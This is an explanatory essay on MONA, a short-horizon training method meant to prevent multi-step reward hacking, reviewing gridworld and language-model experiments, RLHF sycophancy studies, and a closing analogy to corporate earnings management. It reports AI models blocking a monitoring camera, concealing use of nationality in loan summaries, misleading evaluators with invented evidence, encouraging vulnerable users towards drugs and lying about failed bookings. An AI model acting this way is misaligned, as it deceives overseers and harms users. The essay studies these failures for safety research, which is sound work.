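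The MONA model's summaries were good enough to base decisions on, which is a little surprising because no score rewarded the model for including useful facts. Lindner attributed this to short applications and the lack of a length limit on summaries, which let the model repeat nearly everything. He would expect performance to drop if applications were long and summaries had to be short, and he would then have the evaluator also score whether the summary contained the relevant information. MONA's protection against hidden use of nationality depended on keeping outcomes out of the summary's score, since the problem returned when the team scored summaries by simulated decisions.

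### A gridworld with a camera

Two-step episodes can't show what happens as the optimisation horizon gets longer, so Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2 points. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so the agent can lose at most half a point for moving, and getting both boxes in always scores higher than stopping at one.

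The team calculated approval in this environment by working out the best plan for pushing in exactly one box, then scoring each move by how much reward an agent following that plan could still expect. Blocking the camera brings such an agent no closer to its goal, so the move earns no extra approval. Developers could not build this evaluator for a real task, because they would already need to know the correct solution. An agent also cannot persuade the evaluator of anything.

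The team first used value iteration, which calculates the best move in every position, and varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to 50. With a one-step horizon, the agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, initially only from starting positions where the hack takes few moves and eventually from all of them.

Next the team added random errors to the approval scores to imitate an evaluator with poor foresight. The one-step agent then failed more often, because it relied almost entirely on those scores. Agents with somewhat longer horizons could make up for the errors by working out part of the route themselves. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to solve the task but too short to discover the hack. Lindner recalled this range as roughly 5 to 15 steps. Worse approval raises the lower end of the range, because the agent needs a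 longer horizon to solve the task, but it hardly changes the number of steps the hack requires.

An agent with no approval at all also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval. In another version of the task, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. A designer who knew how complicated the easiest hack was could use this to choose a horizon, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice designers won't know and will have to guess cautiously.

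Filan pointed out that people's mistakes have more structure than random noise. Lindner agreed that random noise is a fairly benign kind of error. He thought even approval based on an agent that moved at random would probably be fine, because dangerous hacks are hard to stumble into. A consistent bias that happened to favour preparing for a hack could do more damage. He expects such biases to be uncommon but called this an open question. The question matters for manipulation because an evaluator who has fallen for a model's persuasion makes errors that consistently favour the model.

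The team also trained neural networks in the gridworld, ten times with each method. Heath took the final rates from Google DeepMind's released data. Networks trained with ordinary RL hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%. Networks trained with MONA hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9%. These figures come from the original training runs, so they confirm what the MONA paper reported but don't independently replicate it.

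MONA could have succeeded just by keeping the agent from ever discovering the hack through exploration. Lindner thinks that it does improve exploration as well as incentives. To separate the two effects, the team started training from an agent that already hacked every time. MONA removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many updates as it had needed from scratch. The paper shows the best of three attempts, but all three had similar results. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that changing the incentives is enough by itself, though it relies on an evaluator with perfect foresight.

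### Limits of the experiments

Both language-model environments have two steps, the minimum for a multi-step hack. The longer plans that worry safety researchers appear only in the gridworld. Getting a result across five or ten seeds shows that it is reliable within its environment, but is little evidence that it will hold in other tasks.

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had already had so much training on similar exercises that it had no room to improve. The team therefore prompted it to act as a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, and let training overcome the handicap. Farquhar and colleagues believe that this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. The prompt seems to matter less for the hacking result, because without it ordinary RL still learned the hack and MONA still didn't, although MONA then had nothing new to learn. It matters more for the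 claim that MONA makes models better at the task, since some of the improvement may come from the model ceasing to follow the prompt. The evaluator never received this prompt, so it was a stronger programmer than the model it was judging, whereas MONA is meant for situations where the evaluator is weaker than the model.

The same prompt told the model to write its tests and code without any reasoning. A model that reasons at length before acting could work out within a single step what would impress the evaluator, but none of the three environments tests this.

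The experiments also used environments selected to show hacking. In early versions of the coding environment, the model had so little tendency to hack that it learned safe behaviour under both ordinary RL and MONA. When they launched the paper, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that they had "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make hacking appear and be easy to observe.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA in another language-model environment, with inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what an item was worth to it, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. The researchers expected ordinary RL, which counts rewards over the whole series, to teach the agents to let each other win at very low prices. They expected MONA, which counts one auction at a time, to teach them to bid up to their limits.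 Under ordinary RL the agents tried several ways of coordinating, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents changing at once. The result doesn't count against MONA, because there was no hack for it to prevent, but it shows that ordinary RL can fail to learn a multi-step hack even when the hack earns more reward and the agents have already tried it.

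Other researchers have had mixed success in producing reward hacking through training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 coding models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had less difficulty in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They used ordinary RL to train Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of classic gridworlds. Training raised the models' observable reward, but a hidden score for safe behaviour didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Assigning credit to actions more precisely didn't solve the problem.

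Çağatan and Zhao did not test MONA, and it isn't obvious that MONA would have helped. They think their models settled on strategies that earned reward locally before finding the safer ones. GPT-5-mini, which they tested but did not train, used a strategy of this kind in a racing game, stepping on and off a single reward tile instead of completing laps. One-step training would also reinforce a trick that earns reward this quickly, unless the evaluator recognised it and marked it down.

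As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full replication of either language-model experiment, or a test of MONA on a current model. Arditi and colleagues used a variant of the loan environment and found that models rewarded for using nationality concealed this in their reasoning, even when no evaluator was checking for it. Heath followed up only the gridworld experiment, and the new training runs were short pilots, mostly with one seed each. Replication is difficult partly because only the gridworld code is public. The language-model training used proprietary methods, and the team could not release the loan data directly, although the paper explains how to generate it. In a reply to a comment on Farquhar and colleagues' launch post, one co-author said the team had first tried more realistic settings but had found it very hard to get any multi-step RL to work on language models.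 The core team has since moved on to other projects. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that realistic experiments would by then be much easier to run and were the follow-up work he most wanted to see.

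## Manipulation within a single step: models trained on immediate approval

The MONA experiments gave models little opportunity to manipulate the evaluator scoring them. Chatbots have had that opportunity for years, because developers train them on people's ratings of single replies. This training is the closest thing to a large-scale test of one-step approval.

### How close chatbot training comes to MONA

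The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of this training as a formula. For a message x and a reply y, the chatbot should make the following as large as possible on average:

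r(x, y) − D/β

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, D measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and β sets how hard the training pushes for a high score. The message x can include the whole conversation so far, but the formula has no term for the scores of later replies. If each reply counts as a step, the optimisation horizon is one step, as in MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, agree that the two methods are similar. They think rating single replies is safer than ordinary RL over whole conversations for the same reason that MONA is. But they also state that MONA cannot stop *sycophancy*, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, because a flattering reply scores well on its own.

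Chatbot training differs from MONA in two ways. A MONA evaluator is supposed to consider whether an action will be useful later, while someone choosing between two chatbot replies may spend a minute on it and think only about the replies. Chatbots may therefore make one-step approval look easier to game than it would be with careful evaluators. But MONA is meant for models that understand more than their evaluators, and in most chatbot conversations the model doesn't, so chatbots may also make one-step approval look harder to game than it would be with such models.

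### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether people's approval of a model's answers rose and fell with the answers' correctness. In a reading task, the model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose an answer and argued for it. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and gave one reply per question, so this was one-step optimisation.

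The team tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward was based on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five freelancers then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They were not told whether an answer came from before or after training.

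| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the invented evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments were more consistent. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. The students had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

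Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this apparently strong evidence that one-step approval teaches models to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut them off after fewer than 500. They estimate that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. The reading model therefore usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except an argument that sounded good.

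The critics reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time showing both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, however, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two cases. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem, since the software cut off about a third of the prompts. The software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

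The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary chatbot training teaches models to mislead people. They are more useful as an accidental experiment on what happens when the evaluator can't check the work and honest effort can't raise the score. In that situation, one-step training rewarded persuasion. Once the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, the same kind of approval mostly taught the model to answer correctly. Evaluators of very capable models may also be unable to check the work, though those models would at least be able to do it.

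### Manipulation of particular users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach manipulation. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already co-led a study that found it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In two of the four kinds of conversation they used, therapy and politics, the chatbot gives only one reply, so the training is one-step. In the therapy conversations, a user describes a temptation such as drugs or theft. In the political ones, a user asks a question that reveals an opinion.

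The therapy chatbot at first gave sensible advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users to give in to their temptations, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way and described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving well with everyone else. A short horizon did not prevent this, because the harmful reply received a thumbs-up immediately.

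The other two kinds of conversation have two steps. In one, the booking tool fails, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. The user can't see the failure and approves of the lie immediately, so one-step training would probably reinforce it too. In the other, a hesitant user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to encourage it because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. One-step training would ignore those later ratings, so it should help here, although the researchers call the set-up unrealistic.

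They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that long horizons are harmless. It does suggest that considerable manipulation is already possible with a horizon of one or two steps.

These results all depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to be exploitable. They argue that at least a small minority of real users plausibly gives similar feedback, and that this is enough for a model to learn to manipulate. They expect paid raters to be harder to manipulate, because a model normally knows nothing about the particular rater who will score its reply and so can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. The same reasoning would apply to MONA if developers kept evaluators anonymous and changed them often.

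The researchers tried to remove the manipulation by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, discard conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. This is a clear case of relocation, though in a two-step setting. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline cases to give harmful advice.

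### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released to users an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and it began restoring the previous version on Monday.

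The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It describes the training as scoring each reply the model writes to a prompt, which fits one-step optimisation. But the score combined several signals, and the update also changed the data and the use of memory, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

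Before the release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' ratings. The model was getting worse while its scores improved, and an evaluator who sees only approval scores faces the same situation.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and regret later. But satisfaction measured months afterwards is an outcome reward, which MONA rules out.

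### Whether approval creates flattery or amplifies it

Models may learn most of their flattery before they are trained on ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each family, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Before any training on preferences, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

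A later stage of training produced a larger rise than any of these. OLMo 3, one of the three families, agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after further training on answers that a program can check. Training on outcome rewards that flattery can't influence evidently did not prevent flattery elsewhere.

The preference training in these models used fixed collections of good and bad replies rather than rewarding the models for successful replies of their own, so the study is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on approval. For that kind of training, Shapira and colleagues derive from their formula that a fully trained chatbot gives each possible reply its original probability multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. High-scoring replies therefore become more likely at the expense of the rest.

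Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wrongly tells the travel assistant she doesn't need a visa. The assistant originally agrees with her in 20% of its replies and corrects her in the rest, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. At β = 1, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, so the assistant now agrees 40% of the time. At β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If it had originally agreed in only one reply out of a thousand, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 2. Training on approval amplifies a habit the model already has, and the result depends on both the bias in the scores and how common the habit was before training.

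Real reward models often have this bias. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more replies, and so selecting more strongly for approval, increased sycophancy on questions where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, which were the majority.

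Human raters seem to prefer agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, and the replies were equally agreeable in the rest. Much of this preference was appropriate, because the user was right. However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew to 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, raters preferred the less agreeable reply slightly more often. The preference for agreement apparently depends a great deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

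### Automated evaluators

Having people score every step would be expensive, so large-scale approval training would probably use models as evaluators. Two findings suggest that these evaluators could be unreliable. Some reward models preferred the user's error, and in the reading task that Chandna and colleagues examined, a reward model that couldn't see the passage still gave high scores to plausible arguments.

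Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the instructions to an automated evaluator can cause sycophancy. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a language-model judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 training updates, the models whose judges emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often.

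That effect is small, given that the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random pushed in both directions. Still, asking an evaluator to reward empathy seems harmless, so such a bias is hard to notice in advance. A MONA evaluator told to favour helpful, considerate plans might have the same weakness.

The studies differ in how closely their training matches one-step approval:

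| Evidence | What receives a score | One-step optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues; Chandna and colleagues | One answer to one question | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | One reply | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues, booking and advice | Replies in a two-step conversation | No |
| OpenAI, the GPT-4o update | Single replies | Apparently, with several signals combined |
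| Yang and colleagues, preference stage | Fixed sets of single replies | Yes, but without trial and error |
| Shapira and colleagues, choosing the best reply | One reply | Selection without further training |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, judge instructions | One reply | Yes |

Evaluators in the academic studies were not asked to forecast the long-term effects of a reply. The studies test only half of what MONA proposes, because they combine its short optimisation horizon with fairly short-sighted approval rather than far-sighted approval.

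### Flattery in current models

Sycophancy remains common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The therapy chatbot also relied on personal information, since it could not single out vulnerable users without a description of them.

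Newer models resist some obvious requests for agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as naming a cat. In most model families, older models agreed as often or more often when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral, while newer ones agreed less often. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" but 14 points more often with "maybe?". When users said they had already settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

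One possible explanation is that developers trained their models on questions like those ending in "right?", and the models learned to resist that phrasing but still favour the user's choice. That would again be relocation, from one phrasing to another. Parikh doesn't claim to know the cause, and a model could resist the phrasing for other reasons. The size of the effect also depends on how the neutral question is worded. Most of the decisions have no right answer, so agreeing with the user does little harm, and the test measures how sensitive models are to a user's wishes rather than how often they mislead anyone.

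These results also don't show how much one-step approval contributes today, because commercial models go through many kinds of training and their developers seldom publish the details. The open models that Yang and colleagues studied are small, but they make it easier to see where the flattery comes from.

### Explanations written for auditors

A chatbot mostly tries to satisfy the person it's talking to, whereas a MONA agent would have to satisfy someone who is checking its plans. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that works on cheaper lidar sensors for cars and prints out each proposed step for auditors to score. Clear explanations score better, so training would at first encourage the AI to explain its reasons clearly. He expects the explanations to become increasingly elaborate, then subtly manipulative and finally false, at least where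 the auditors can't check them.

No study described here follows this whole progression. The reading model's convincing inventions come closest, but that model seldom had the information it needed to be right. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain an action before the evaluator scores it. They acknowledge that this can make single-step hacking more likely, but without the explanation, the evaluator may not recognise a good plan that isn't obvious.

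Byrnes nevertheless considers this manipulation much less dangerous than manipulation that helps an AI gain power. An auditor who overrates a lidar design gives the AI a high score, but no money, computers or way to escape. The training also can't reward small grabs for power that happened to work, because it never reinforces what the AI does in the outside world. This ranking is sensible, but the less dangerous kind can still do serious harm, since an AI like the therapy chatbot doesn't need power to encourage people to take drugs.

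The ranking also depends on the manipulation being used only to win approval. An AI that thinks for a long time before each proposal can improve its score by working out how the auditors will react, and Byrnes worries that this skill could carry over to other kinds of manipulation. Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that manipulation can spread, since harmful behaviour that their models learned in one scenario consistently appeared in related scenarios, and often in quite different kinds of conversation. All of it still served to win approval, so the study doesn't show that a model would go on to seek power.

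### Whether single-step manipulation is easier to catch

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, accept the risk of single-step hacking partly because they think it is "often easier to detect and prevent" than the multi-step kind. They call this argument pragmatic and make it conditional on designers keeping each step small enough to evaluate accurately. They add that a single step with very large consequences can also be hard to evaluate. In his interview with Filan, Lindner presented his point about attack surface as an intuition. Neither the paper nor the interview includes a measurement.

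Williams and colleagues found that language-model judges could usually recognise harmful replies in the therapy and political conversations, which have one step, but often failed to in the booking and advice conversations, which have two. This fits the claim that single-step manipulation is easier to detect. But the conversations also differ in subject, and encouraging theft is more blatant than raising doubts about a trip to New York, so the number of steps may not be the reason. A proper test would use the same task and evaluators, teach models single-step and multi-step hacks that raise the score equally, and count how many of each the evaluators catch.

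Single-step manipulation can also be hard to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the manipulative models often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved those scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor reading that reasoning would see what looked like good intentions.

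There is still good reason to expect some advantage from training on immediate approval, because a single-step hack is contained in one reply, which a second evaluator can examine later with more time and better information. The answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, and comparing their judgements with those of the hurried evaluators exposed the wrong answers. A multi-step hack may survive this check, since each step can look acceptable even to someone who examines it slowly.

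However, the second evaluator has to look at the right replies. If a chatbot manipulates only 2% of its users, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of those users. Reading 300 would reduce the chance to about 0.2%, provided that the conversations come from real use or the training data. A general test that includes no vulnerable users would miss the problem no matter how many questions it included.

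## Managers judged on short-term numbers

Investors judged managers on short-term numbers long before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. A listed American company reports its earnings, or profit, every quarter. Investors use the figure to estimate the company's long-term earnings, and they compare it with the same quarter a year earlier and with analysts' average forecast. When managers make accounting or business decisions to report a particular figure, accountants call it *earnings management*.

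### Two ways to raise this quarter's earnings

Suppose a company that makes hospital scanners is about to miss its earnings forecast by $2 million. It counts a sale when it delivers a scanner, but hospitals may pay months later, so it has to estimate how much they will never pay. Hospitals owe it $100 million. If the finance chief lowers this estimate from 4% to 2%, earnings rise by $2 million and nothing else about the company changes. Accountants call such adjustments, which make up the difference between earnings and cash flow, *accruals*.

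Accruals tend to reverse. If 4% of the debts do go bad, the company has to report the missing $2 million later. Finance chiefs told Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, that they hope growth will cover these reversals, but acknowledged that small adjustments can build up into a large write-off if the company's condition keeps getting worse.

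The scanner company could instead postpone $2 million of research. This is called *real* manipulation because it changes what the company does as well as what it reports. Earnings rise by the same amount, the figure is accurate, and the company breaks no accounting rule. But the next scanner arrives late, and investors can't easily tell the cut from a sensible saving.

Cutting research is a convenient way to raise short-term profit. Under American accounting rules, companies deduct research spending from profit immediately, whereas they spread the cost of a factory over many years. Terry (2022) reports in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* that research spending equals about 60% of profits at a typical company in his data, so even a modest cut noticeably raises earnings. In 2008, about 40% of American companies' internal research budgets went on materials, specialised equipment and facilities,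 some of which managers can cut without dismissing anyone.

Managers have to make real cuts before the year ends, but they can still adjust accounting estimates afterwards, according to HKUST's (2013) summary of research by Amy Zang, an accounting researcher at the Hong Kong university.

### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers may sacrifice long-term value to inflate current earnings even if investors cannot be systematically fooled. Many economists used to argue that managers who care about the share price have no reason to do this, because investors know that managers inflate earnings and allow for it. On that view, the way to get a high share price is to run the company well.

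His model starts with the earnings a company would report in year t if its managers never inflated them. These natural earnings have two parts:

n(t) = z(t) + v(t)

The lasting part, z, drifts up or down at random from year to year. The other part, v, is luck that affects one year only. Neither managers nor investors can observe them separately, so after a good year investors can't be sure whether the company has improved. They forecast future earnings with a weighted average of past years, in which the latest year gets a weight α. Let k be the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the luck. Then

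α = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

If luck dominates, k and α are both close to zero, because one year's earnings barely help predict the next year's. If k is 0.5, α is also 0.5.

Managers can add an amount b to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by skipping an investment. Reported earnings are

e(t) = n(t) + b(t) − c(b(t−1))

Here c is what last year's borrowing costs this year. The first dollar costs 1 + r, where r is the return shareholders require, so it does no harm. Further dollars cost more, because managers give up the least profitable investments first and then better ones. The company's long-run value is therefore highest when managers borrow nothing.

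The managers own shares. They expect to sell a fraction π of them this year at the market price, P(t), and to keep the rest. (Stein gives several reasons why π might be above zero, including the chance of a takeover that forces them to sell.) The company pays out all its earnings as dividends, so the managers try to maximise

e(t) + π·P(t) + (1 − π)·e(t+1)/(1 + r)

One more borrowed dollar adds 1 to this year's earnings. It also makes investors expect α more in every future year, which raises the share price by α/r. Against this, it lowers next year's earnings by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed. Managers stop where the gain equals the loss:

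c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + π·α/r]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that shareholders require a 10% return and managers expect to sell 5% of their shares. If α is 0.5, an extra dollar of earnings raises the share price by 0.5/0.1, or $5. Managers will then borrow until the last dollar costs the company $1.45 next year. That means they turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 45%, although shareholders require only 10%.

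| Situation | Share of holdings sold (π) | Weight on latest earnings (α) | Next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers ignore the current share price | 0% | 0.5 | $1.10 |
| The example above | 5% | 0.5 | $1.45 |
| A takeover becomes more likely | 10% | 0.5 | $1.83 |
| A young biotechnology company | 5% | 0.1 | $1.22 |

Investors can work this out too. Suppose natural earnings are $100 million and borrowing b million reduces the next year's earnings by 1.1·b + 0.05·b² million. In the example, managers borrow about $3.5 million every year and lose about $4.4 million to the previous year's borrowing, so they report about $99 million. Investors expect this and add back the difference to get the correct figure of $100 million. Nobody is misled, but reported earnings are about $1 million lower than if managers had never started borrowing.

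A manager who stopped borrowing would still have to absorb the $4.4 million from last year, so she would report about $95.6 million. Investors would assume that she had borrowed as usual and conclude that natural earnings had fallen by about $3.5 million. They would expect half of that drop to last, and at a required return of 10%, the company's market value would fall by about $17 million. If investors instead took her figures at face value, she would be tempted to inflate them. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which honesty would leave everyone better off but can't last.

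The result depends on investors not seeing the sacrifice. If they could see exactly how much a manager had invested, cutting the investment would not make the company's long-run profits look higher. Investors can easily see a new factory, but extra staff time spent on clients, or a low price that will win loyal customers, looks to them like lower profit. An evaluator who knows how much results are inflated on average can correct for it, but this doesn't remove anyone's reason to inflate them. That could also matter for people who score AI systems.

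Stein's explanation is consistent with some of the evidence that people have used against short-termism. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, but they should also rise if short-termist managers approve only projects that return 45%, because investors would welcome the few projects approved. Young companies with heavy losses can also have high share prices. In the model, this is because investors can't tell much about these companies' future from their current earnings, so it doesn't follow that established companies are equally free of pressure.

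Stein also describes Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that had been investing in small technology firms whose running costs did not appear in its income statement. In 1985 a change in accounting standards brought those costs into its reported profit, and they averaged 18% of profits over the next three years. New investment in the small firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while in-house research kept growing. One company is weak evidence, and it may have had other reasons for investing less, but the case fits the idea that what evaluators see affects which investments managers make.

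### What finance chiefs admit

Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. They asked those surveyed what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if near the end of a quarter it looked likely to miss its earnings target. 79.9% agreed that it would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% that it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 27.9% agreed that it would draw on reserves set aside earlier, and 7.9% that it would change accounting assumptions.

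In another question, the company could take on a project returning 16% when its capital cost 12%. If the company would still meet the analysts' forecast, executives put the chance of accepting the project at 80% on average. If the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents a share, the average fell to 59%. Graham and colleagues expected the average to rise again for a company that was going to miss by a wide margin anyway, but it was only 52%. This suggests that executives dislike lower earnings in general as well as missed targets. Stein's model, which contains no targets, would explain the dislike of lower earnings in general.

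The executives also valued smooth earnings. When asked how much value their company would sacrifice to avoid uneven earnings, 52% said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. In one interview, an executive described a company that made an unexpected $400 million gain on a sale and bought financial contracts to spread the gain over ten quarters.

The survey asked about hypothetical situations, and some summaries make the answers sound stronger than they were. HKUST describes the 80% as finance chiefs who had actually cut such spending. The abstract of Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's 2004 working paper reports that 55% would avoid starting "a very positive NPV project" (one worth much more than it costs) if it meant missing the forecast, whereas the survey item mentions only a delay and a small sacrifice. Only 10.4% of the executives who received the survey replied. Most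 replied soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when they may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the books.

The interviews help explain why executives feel comfortable about it. Most thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because they expected a missed target to cause a damaging fall in the share price. Fifteen of the 20 thought every company would or should take such steps, provided they were legal and the sacrifice wasn't too large.

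### When chief executives can sell their shares

Studies of real companies have to separate short-term pressure from everything else that affects investment. A chief executive who expects bad years ahead might sensibly sell shares and cut research even without such pressure. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, got around this by looking at when shares *vest*, meaning when executives become free to sell shares they received as pay. Executives often sell some soon afterwards, so vesting raises Stein's π. The dates mostly follow from grants made several years earlier, so they are unlikely to depend on the company's current prospects.

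The study compared quarters in which different amounts of the chief executive's shares and options vested. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount vesting was associated with $140,000 more in share sales by the chief executive and slower growth in research and capital spending. The slowdown was equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to beat the analysts' forecast narrowly in quarters with more vesting, but no more likely to beat it by a wide margin.

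The evidence favours short-termism as the explanation for the cuts, although Edmans and colleagues could not observe whether the abandoned investments would have paid off. If a stronger interest in today's share price had instead restrained chief executives who usually invest too much, there should have been other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales. The researchers found none. The effect was also generally weaker where chief executives had more to lose from long-term damage, for example because they were younger and had longer careers ahead. The results held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old, so they are unlikely to be explained by boards timing vesting for quarters with few good opportunities.

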